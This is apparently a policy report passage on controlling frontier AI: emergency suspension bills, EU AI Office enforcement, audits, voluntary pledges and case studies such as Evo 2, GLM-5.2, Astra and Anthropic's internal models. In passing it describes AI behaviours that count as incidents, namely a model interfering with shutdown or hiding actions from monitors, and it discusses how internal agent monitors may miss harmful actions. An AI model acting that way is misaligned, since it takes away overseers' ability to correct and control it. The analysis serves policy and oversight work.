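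Heavier controls need stronger evidence. Suppose officials suspect that a model will enable attacks causing $50 billion of damage. Its developer earns $20 billion a year, so a 45-day suspension would cost about $2.5 billion in sales. If the suspension would prevent the attacks, it is worthwhile when there is more than a 5% chance that the suspicion is right. A $5 million outside test with an even chance of exposing the problem in time is worthwhile when that chance is more than 0.02%. Officials could therefore order the test on a weak suspicion, and a bad result might then justify the suspension.

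| Finding | Controls it supports | What it doesn't justify by itself |
|---|---|---|
| The model is over a compute line | Registration, testing, incident reports | Suspension or a refusal to allow release |
| The model is over a capability line | Outside audits, security requirements, limited access until safeguards work | A permanent ban |
| Serious harm is imminent | A short suspension or restriction | An order without an end date |
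| The next step could cause harm that nobody can reverse | Permission before that step, such as publishing the weights | A halt to all development |

The last row allows officials to act on weaker evidence because they may not get a second chance. A developer can switch off a hosted model but can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Export controls and international limits also require a finding that the danger depends on what people in other countries do.

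Similar reasoning should determine who imposes a control. A legislature should decide on bans and permanent duties, because these affect many people and can wait for a debate. An agency with technical staff is better at interpreting test results. Only an emergency justifies letting one official stop a model and defend the decision later.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

The FRONTIER Act would give that power to the US Commerce Secretary. The U.S. House of Representatives text lets the Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, including during training or internal use. The procedure has six steps:

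1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the risk exists and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets a warning first, with a chance to respond and fix the problem. If there is no time for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. The department has to hand over the information it relied on and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
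3. The provisional order expires after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner. The Secretary can't issue another one on the same facts.
4. Before it expires, the Secretary may replace it with a final order lasting 90 days. This requires a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons.
5. The Secretary may renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, each time with a new finding based on current facts.
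6. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington and then appeal. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it, and the judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

A developer that waits 10 days to request a hearing might not get a decision until day 40. The Secretary then has five days to issue a final order, which could run until day 135. If the developer requests the hearing on the first day, it gets a decision by day 31, and the provisional order ends by day 38 unless a final order replaces it.

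The Secretary can order the suspension of a whole model, or only of its use by one group of users, for one purpose or through one means of access. The order would normally also apply to later models trained largely on the suspended model's answers, so a developer couldn't escape it by distillation.

The danger of abuse is greatest in the first 45 days. Until a final order replaced the provisional one, a court could hear only a claim that the law or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. If the Secretary let the provisional order expire, a judge might never examine the evidence. The hearing offers limited protection because the department that issued the order would also decide whether it was justified.

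The bill has another loophole. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a finding, but only if the department has published methods for such assessments, so a Secretary could avoid the requirement by not publishing any.

Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days, which is some protection. The bill could also allow a court to review an order within those 45 days while the order stays in effect. Supporters could argue that a judge shouldn't delay an urgent order while learning how a model works, but this kind of review wouldn't delay it.

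### A shutdown by Homeland Security or by a judge

The AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to the Homeland Security Secretary. The U.S. House text allows the Secretary to act only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Some covered incidents involve deaths or heavy damage, but others need not hurt anyone, such as a model interfering with a shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from a monitoring system. The department could therefore respond to some early warnings, but it couldn't order a halt just because testers had found that a model could design a weapon.

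The order must be proportionate to the incident. Under the bill, the department must also consider requiring companies to have milder options ready, such as slowing a system down, disabling one ability, or moving customers to an earlier version. A hospital that uses the model to schedule operations would much rather have an earlier version than lose the model entirely.

But the order has no expiry date. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime, and the request fails automatically if the department doesn't answer within five days. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. It would reach a court sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, but if it lost, the shutdown could continue indefinitely.

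Under Anthropic's draft bill, as Baker Botts explains, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. All other federal agencies would lose the power to suspend one. A judge has less reason than a minister to favour or punish a particular company, but needs time to understand the technical evidence before deciding.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
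|---|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a model | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| What must be shown | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident has happened | Foreseeable, near-term catastrophic risk |
| When a court can review the evidence | After a final order | Once the order is issued | Before the model is halted |
| Main danger | Up to 45 days without court review | Acting too late, or for too long | Losing time in court |

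The information might also arrive late. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would require outside evaluators to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. If the evaluators took the full 72 hours, an attack as long as the one on Hugging Face would be over before the department heard about it.

It would be better to let an official stop a model immediately for about a week and require a judge's approval for anything longer. A mistaken order would then cost the $20 billion developer about $380 million instead of $2.5 billion.

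### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government has already stopped access to AI models without any of these procedures. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Officials feared that people could get around the models' safeguards, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone (Fortune, 2026).

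On 26 June the government relaxed the order, allowing Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the restrictions, it withdrew them for both models.

The department relied on its power to keep technology from foreign armies and spies. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented because it targeted the mere use of a model. An article on Rep. Liccardo's office website said the government had given no official explanation. The Institute for Law & AI described the result as a "de facto licensing regime" and called for a proper statute. Anthropic didn't object to such a power in principle. A statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) supported a legal process for blocking unsafe models that was "transparent,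 fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The case shows that a government can act and reverse itself quickly. But without a published finding, outsiders can't judge whether the danger justified the shutdown. Some would suspect a political motive, because Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the administration over separate Pentagon restrictions. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging unlawful retaliation. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the restrictions, while an appeals court in Washington refused to halt them. This doesn't prove that the June order was retaliation, but written reasons would have made the suspicion easier to test.

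The FRONTIER Act would only partly prevent a repeat. It would be the only legal way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but officials could still cite a different reason, such as ordinary espionage. An 18-day suspension under the act could also end before any court reviewed the evidence.

### How the EU AI Office enforces its rules

The European Commission works more gradually, through its AI Office. The office first learns which models carry systemic risk from developers' notifications or the Commission's own designations. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the three main powers the office then has, which took effect on 2 August 2026.

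The mildest measure is a request for information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the provider must supply and by when, and the fines for false or incomplete answers. The office may hold informal talks with the provider first.

If the answers aren't good enough, the office can evaluate the model itself. A recital in the Act, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), says independent experts should be able to do this on the office's behalf. The office can then demand corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, as Mondaq explains. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million.

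The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date fits better, because Borak (2026) reported on the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests from the Commission. One covered security, independent outside evaluations, and how providers monitor their models after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. The Commission asked them for those summaries and for an account of how they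 comply with copyright law.

This is proportionate because the office put its safety questions to developers of the most capable models, and the companies in the second set had already had a chance to cooperate. But Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* points out that a request is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

Each step also takes skilled people. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, only 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. If the office can't evaluate models properly, companies have much less reason to fear the later steps or comply with its requests. The office has opened channels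 for complaints and whistleblowers, which may help it decide where to look.

### Getting reliable evidence from the developers

All these controls depend on evidence that developers mostly hold. A minister can't make an honest finding about an unreleased model without knowing what it did in testing. Governments can get this evidence in four ways.

| Source | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
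| Reports by the developer | Cheap, and the developer knows the most | The developer chooses what to test and how to describe it |
| Licensed verifiers | Outsiders see confidential records | The developer usually pays them |
| Government testing | Testers can use classified information about threats | Few governments have enough experts |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders see problems as they develop | They may come to identify with the company |

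In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that published reports can't be enough on their own, because some details have to stay secret and outsiders can't tell whether a company has softened or withheld bad results. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its security and how it makes safety decisions. The auditors could read the most sensitive documents on site, under strict confidentiality agreements.

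They propose four levels of assurance. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mainly assess a particular system. At level 2, the proposed near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors get more access and look at risks across the company. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at level 4, and nobody can carry out an audit at level 3 or 4 yet. A clean audit today is therefore decent evidence when the company cooperates, but weak if it is determined to hide something.

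Financial conflicts of interest are a problem even when companies cooperate. If a developer pays $5 million a year to an auditor of its choice, the auditor risks losing the contract by being strict. Brundage and colleagues suggest new ways of paying for audits, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry jobs, and a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, with government-approved standards. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and might gain work if audits became compulsory, but their proposals would restrict those organisations too.

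The FRONTIER Act would put some of this into law by requiring yearly audits and licensed verifiers for the largest developers. A verifier would have to show that it is independent of the industry, and it could lose its licence if models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected.

The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Without that protection, few firms would take the job, since one mistake could bankrupt them. But the protection would leave victims with one fewer party to sue, and the threat of losing a licence would have to keep verifiers careful.

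A yearly audit can become outdated within weeks because developers keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The FRONTIER Act similarly gives a verifier seven days to report that an earlier favourable conclusion is no longer valid.

Embedded evaluators could respond faster still because they would work inside the company. ANI reported in September 2026, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, that Anthropic had committed to having such evaluators and that OpenAI had pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI might have seen the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the worst of the attack on Hugging Face. To act on it, the evaluator would also have needed the power to stop the test, or a duty to tell someone who had that power.

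Government testing makes the most sense where classified information matters, as with weapons, or where an agency is about to impose a heavy control and shouldn't rely on a contractor the developer pays. Licensed verifiers can do most of the routine work, but the government should repeat some of their tests to find out which verifiers are too lenient.

### Voluntary commitments

A company can also promise to impose controls on itself. This is quick and needs no legislation, but the company can withdraw the promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

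In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company reasoned that if a careful developer stops and its rivals don't, the technology will still be developed, but less careful companies will have more influence over it.

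That is a serious argument, and the four states in the last section faced the same problem. But a company with a long lead can pause without losing much, so the revised policy removes the pledge in the situation where the company would be most tempted to cut corners. Companies do still slow down by choice, as OpenAI did with Astra and Anthropic did with its 14-day wait, but the public can't count on them to do it next time.

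A joint promise might solve this, because no company would have to go first. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord probably appealed to the companies because each could accept an auditor without risking a fine, knowing that major rivals had promised the same.

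No court can enforce the accord, however. If an auditor found a serious problem a week before a major release, the company could ignore the auditor's advice, and the other signatories might then decide that their own restraint was pointless. The accord is useful mainly as a trial run, since Congress may learn from it which kinds of audit work before making any compulsory.

Making voluntary promises binding gives developers a reason to promise less. California, for example, can fine a large developer for breaking its published safety plan. The FRONTIER Act would counter this by having officials set minimum requirements for the plans. A large developer that made a major change to its plan would also have to publish a justification within 30 days. If the minimum requirements included conditions for stopping a dangerous project, a company couldn't delete those conditions from its plan.

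### Reviewing and withdrawing controls

Officials have little incentive to lift controls. If an official lifts a restriction and a disaster follows, people will blame her, but few will notice if she keeps a useless restriction for ten years. Controls therefore need an expiry date or regular review.

The FRONTIER Act has good rules for ending emergency orders. Each order must state what would end it, and the Secretary must withdraw it once those conditions are met or the danger has passed. The developer can apply for withdrawal and must get an answer within 14 days. In the EU, a provider can ask the Commission to reassess a model's systemic-risk status, and the Commission's guidelines for providers explain how.

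Automatic expiry can also remove a control that is still needed, because officials were busy or the legislature was deadlocked. That risk is acceptable for a 45-day suspension, but it would be unwise to let security requirements for the most dangerous models lapse because of a missed vote. For permanent duties, it is safer to require a review every year or two and keep the duty in force until someone decides to change it.

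Suppose a government lets only 200 vetted organisations use a model that is very good at hacking. It could agree to widen access once hospitals have repaired 90% of the serious flaws the model found in their software and outside testers can no longer get past the model's safeguards. It should also reconsider the limit if an equally capable open-weight model appears, since criminals could use that one instead.

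Access could grow to 5,000 organisations and then to the public, with 30 days at each stage to look for new attacks. If attacks rose, officials could return to the previous stage. They couldn't do that after the developer had published the weights, so permission to publish should come last and require the strongest evidence that the model is safe.

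## Five systems taken through the procedure

The five systems below get different results, and in each case a different step decides the matter. The CV-screening tool is the invented product of the forty-person firm described at the start. The other four are real:

- Evo 2, a model of DNA from the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, and its partners
- GLM-5.2, an open-weight general-purpose model from the Chinese company Z.ai
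- Astra, the OpenAI model that crossed the company's highest cyber threshold
- the unreleased models that Anthropic uses for its own research

| Step | CV-screening tool | Evo 2 | GLM-5.2 | Astra | Anthropic's internal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do ordinary rules leave a gap? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What should the rule apply to? | The use | Training data and DNA orders | Publication of the weights | The model and its developer | The developer |
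| Training compute | Irrelevant | 2.2 × 10^24 | 4 to 6 × 10^24 for similar models | Probably above 10^26 | Probably above 10^26 |
| Dangerous capability | None | Designs DNA; no agreed threshold | Cyber skills of the leaders 4 to 7 months earlier | Above the highest cyber threshold | Near a threshold for research speed |
| Added risk | No catastrophic risk | Unclear, perhaps larger for experts | Depends on existing open models | High until defenders repair their software | Unclear |
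| Can officials apply a risk limit? | Yes, to error rates | Not yet | Roughly | Roughly | Not yet |
| Can one state act alone? | Yes | Not on DNA orders | No | Mostly | Partly, since rivals may not slow down |
| Result | Use-based rules | Data controls and DNA screening | Tests before release, better defences after it | Audits, security duties and staged access | Prompt reports and outside evaluators |
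| Deciding step | The gap | Dual-use potential | Matching the control | The capability threshold | Scope |

### A CV-screening tool

Suppose the firm's tool recommends 30% of men for an interview but only 20% of equally qualified women. If 50,000 women apply through it in a year, about 5,000 miss an interview they should have had. This harm is serious and would grow if large employers bought the tool, but a bad ranking has no credible path to mass deaths. A regulator can find the problem by comparing the two rates, and employers can correct the rankings and invite the rejected women back. Use-based rules are enough, so the procedure ends at the first step.

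Those rules still have to be in force, and the EU's high-risk duties for hiring software don't start until December 2027. Until then, applicants have to rely on older laws against discrimination and misuse of data. That is a reason to enforce the older laws well, not to make the firm apply for a licence.

### A biological design model

Evo 2 learned patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text, and it can propose new sequences. Its developers report that it has 40 billion parameters and that they trained it on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The standard formula gives 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. That is below both the EU's compute threshold, which is more than four times higher, and the American states' threshold, which is about 45 times higher.

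More compute might not bring such a model under these laws either. The California code reproduced by Counsel Stack covers only models with general output that can adapt to many tasks, and a model that works only with DNA hardly fits that description. The EU Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*), so Evo 2 may be exempt. Revenue tests are also a poor fit because, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, most AI models for science come from universities and government institutions.

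A legislature could set a lower compute threshold for biology. President Biden's 2023 order set one at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and Evo 2 was trained with more than 20 times that many. But a low threshold can't distinguish a model of crop genomes from a model of dangerous viruses, so it would require many harmless research projects to file reports.

Data controls are more precise. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data, to make the model weak where misuse would be worst while keeping most of its scientific value. But vaccine researchers lose a useful tool as a result, and because Evo 2's weights are public, its developers can't control what other people train it on later. Data controls are therefore most promising for dangerous data that nobody has published yet, which laboratories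 could share only with vetted researchers.

The other option is to screen DNA orders. A design can't infect anyone until somebody makes it, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can check both the sequence and the customer. Suppose sellers handle a million orders a year and review one in every hundred more closely, at $200 each. Those reviews would cost $2 million a year, far less than a licensing scheme for models.

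Screening protects people only if all sellers do it, so it should be compulsory. Governments need to agree on this requirement because customers can order from abroad. Screening software recognises known dangers more easily than new designs, so sellers would have to keep testing and updating it.

Screening also covers designs from general-purpose models, which a rule on biological models would miss. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that Claude designed working binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, for 14 of 15 targets. Such proteins can be useful in medicine, so a ban on the ability would sacrifice possible medical benefits.

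The outcome for Evo 2 therefore depends on the dual-use step. The model has large benefits, and a rule on it would achieve little because its weights are already public. A rule on DNA orders can still stop a dangerous design from becoming a physical threat.

### An open-weight model a few months behind the leaders

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI compared open and closed models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

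Epoch's data also shows why a compute threshold is a poor way to identify such models. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scored 148 after about 5.8 × 10^24 training operations. Grok 4, a closed model from six months earlier, scored 147 after an estimated 5 × 10^26, 86 times as many. Epoch calls the Grok estimate speculative, but even if it is ten times too high, Grok 4 would still be above the EU's threshold, while Kimi K2.5 is below it.

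The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked specifically at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which reports two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer simulations, and nobody was defending the simulated networks. Open models had been 6 to 10 months behind for most of 2025, so the lag seems to have shrunk.

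Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's tests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* likewise says GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind on ability but far behind on safety. Attackers may also save money by using an open model once it catches up. At advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

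A control on closed models that lasts only four to seven months mainly gives defenders time to prepare. How much that is worth depends on how fast they work:

| Time needed to repair half of the remaining flaws | Unrepaired after 4 months | Unrepaired after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 6% | Less than 1% |
| Four months | 50% | 30% |

Even a short control prevents most of the harm if organisations repair their software quickly. If they are slow, the control mostly postpones the harm, and the money might be better spent helping them with repairs.

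Restricting access to a closed model is better than delaying its release. If a government delays the release by two months while open developers carry on as before, the four-month lag shrinks to two, and defenders who have to wait for the release have less time. With restricted access, defenders can start work at once, and they could start even earlier if developers shared models before release. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release.

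These are benefits of controlling closed models. The deciding fact for GLM-5.2 is that nobody can recall its weights. The best time to act was before publication, when testers could have compared it with existing open models. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) recommends controlling specific high-risk capabilities and leaving the rest of a model alone. Under that approach, a developer could release a model that adds little to what existing open models can do. A developer whose model would be the first open one able to find and exploit unknown flaws on its own should delay release until defenders have had time to use something equally capable.

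The FRONTIER Act would partly support such a rule. The U.S. House of Representatives text lists releasing weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment. But the bill covers only models above 10^26 operations, and an American rule can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model in China. Governments outside China can therefore respond to models like GLM-5.2 only with better defences and diplomacy.

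### A closed model over its developer's highest cyber threshold

Astra needs stronger controls because of its capability. OpenAI found that it had reached the Critical level and released it with limits on its strongest cyber features. That finding justifies outside audits, strict security for the weights, and access that widens in stages. It doesn't justify a suspension unless someone shows that serious harm is imminent despite the restrictions.

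The definition of catastrophic risk in California's law includes expert help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not with cyber weapons. A cyberattack counts if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If a gang directed Astra through every step of an attack on fifty hospitals, the harm might fall outside the definition, no matter how many people died.

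The FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons to the list. It would also require an outside assessment of the largest developers at least every six months, and officials could order an extra one after a serious incident or a major change to the model. A developer that refused to give its assessor access could owe up to $1 million a day. A full year of fines would total at most $365 million, less than 2% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The threat of an emergency order might do more to make such a company cooperate.

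The restrictions on Astra also need a review date. If the lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model with similar cyber skills would appear between January and April 2027. Restricting Astra would then protect people much less. AISI warns, however, that the past lag can't show whether open models will match the large jumps closed models have made since April 2026.

A later test suggests they may need longer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 at hacking but well behind the leading American models. OpenAI and the government should therefore plan a first review for January and base the decision on tests of the open models available by then.

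### A model that only its developer uses

A rule that takes effect when a model goes on sale does not cover a model that stays inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that developers often run internal models with fewer safeguards and may let them change code or start training runs. Officials may not know that such a model exists, because there are no customers to complain and no product for researchers to test.

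The first three rows of the table cover the four laws and bills that Kwon and Casper compared in early 2026, with California's and New York's laws in one row. The last row comes from the text of the FRONTIER Act.

| Law or bill | What it requires for internal use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| California's and New York's frontier laws | Large developers cover internal use in their safety plans and send the state a confidential risk summary every three months | No definition of "extensive" internal use, and no independent check of the summaries |
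| EU AI Act | Possibly risk assessment and incident reports | Lawyers disagree about whether it applies |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill | Developers hand over code, data and weights on request | Officials must already know whom to ask, and the ban on non-compliant models covers only outside release |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Large developers send summaries every three months, and the largest also need outside assessment | Not yet law |

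Pistillo calls the European position an open question. The Act covers an AI system that a provider puts into service for its own use. A recital treats a general-purpose model as on the market once its provider builds it into such a system. That suggests the Act applies to an internal research assistant.

But the Act also has exceptions for scientific research and for testing before release. Kwon and Casper doubt that the research exception covers work on a company's next commercial model. Even if they are right, a developer does not have to submit its most detailed report until it places the model on the market. Before then, officials would mainly see a general safety plan and reports of serious incidents.

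Anthropic has published the best figures so far on internal use. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, summarising the company's September 2026 post, reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude didn't work with full autonomy in any area the company measured. Anthropic rated itself, using its own models to assess its own records, including Slack messages.

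Even an accurate figure for Claude's share of the work wouldn't measure how much faster the work is going. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people still have to supervise Claude and wait for experiments to finish.

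The post also describes how Anthropic watches its agents. About 30,000 were working at any one time on its busiest internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before an agent takes it. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. Each week, a second system flags about 100,000 records for further automated review and passes about 50 to people.

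A company can evidently monitor internal use on a large scale, but the figures can't show how much the monitors miss. If every blocked action was harmful and the first monitor caught 90% of harmful actions, it missed more than 2,000 in a month. An outside evaluator could plant harmless test cases among the agents' actions and count how many the monitor caught.

This case depends on the rule's scope, because the rule has to apply to the developer before any release. It should require the developer to give notice within days when a new model starts doing a large share of the company's research. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so a quarterly summary could describe a model the company had already replaced.

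Outside evaluators could then check the developer's claims. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give several organisations access comparable to that of its employees. A law could make that access compulsory and require the evaluators to report serious problems to the government. The evidence so far doesn't justify a ban on using models for research.

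### The inputs that judges would dispute

Few reasonable people would demand a licence for the CV tool or want Astra sold without restrictions. Reasonable people would disagree more about the other three systems.

The disagreement over Evo 2 would be about how much a design model helps a trained biologist. If laboratory skill and materials limit such a person, DNA screening and data controls are probably enough. If the hard part is finding a design that works, there is a case for testing these models before anyone publishes the weights. The laboratory trial can't settle this because its participants were novices.

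For GLM-5.2, the disputed input is the lag. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI put it at three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, so the lag depends on the skill. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A lag measured at four months could therefore be nearly eight. If organisations need four months to repair half of their remaining flaws, the extra time would cut the unrepaired share from 50% to about 25%, which would make a control on closed models considerably more useful.

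For Anthropic's internal models, judges would disagree about how much AI speeds up research and whether to trust the developer's own answer. According to Webull, an investment platform, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low in its August risk report and said it didn't believe its work was going twice as fast. But it had become less confident because its most concrete tests were reaching their limit.

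METR (2026) had already judged that an earlier Anthropic report, from February, didn't adequately support its conclusion about this risk. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

Outsiders can't easily resolve the dispute with public data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* adds that nearly all the useful evidence comes from what companies choose to release. Someone who trusts Anthropic's figures might be satisfied with regular reports. Someone who doesn't would want evaluators inside the company first, and might also want a waiting period before each new model helps build the next.
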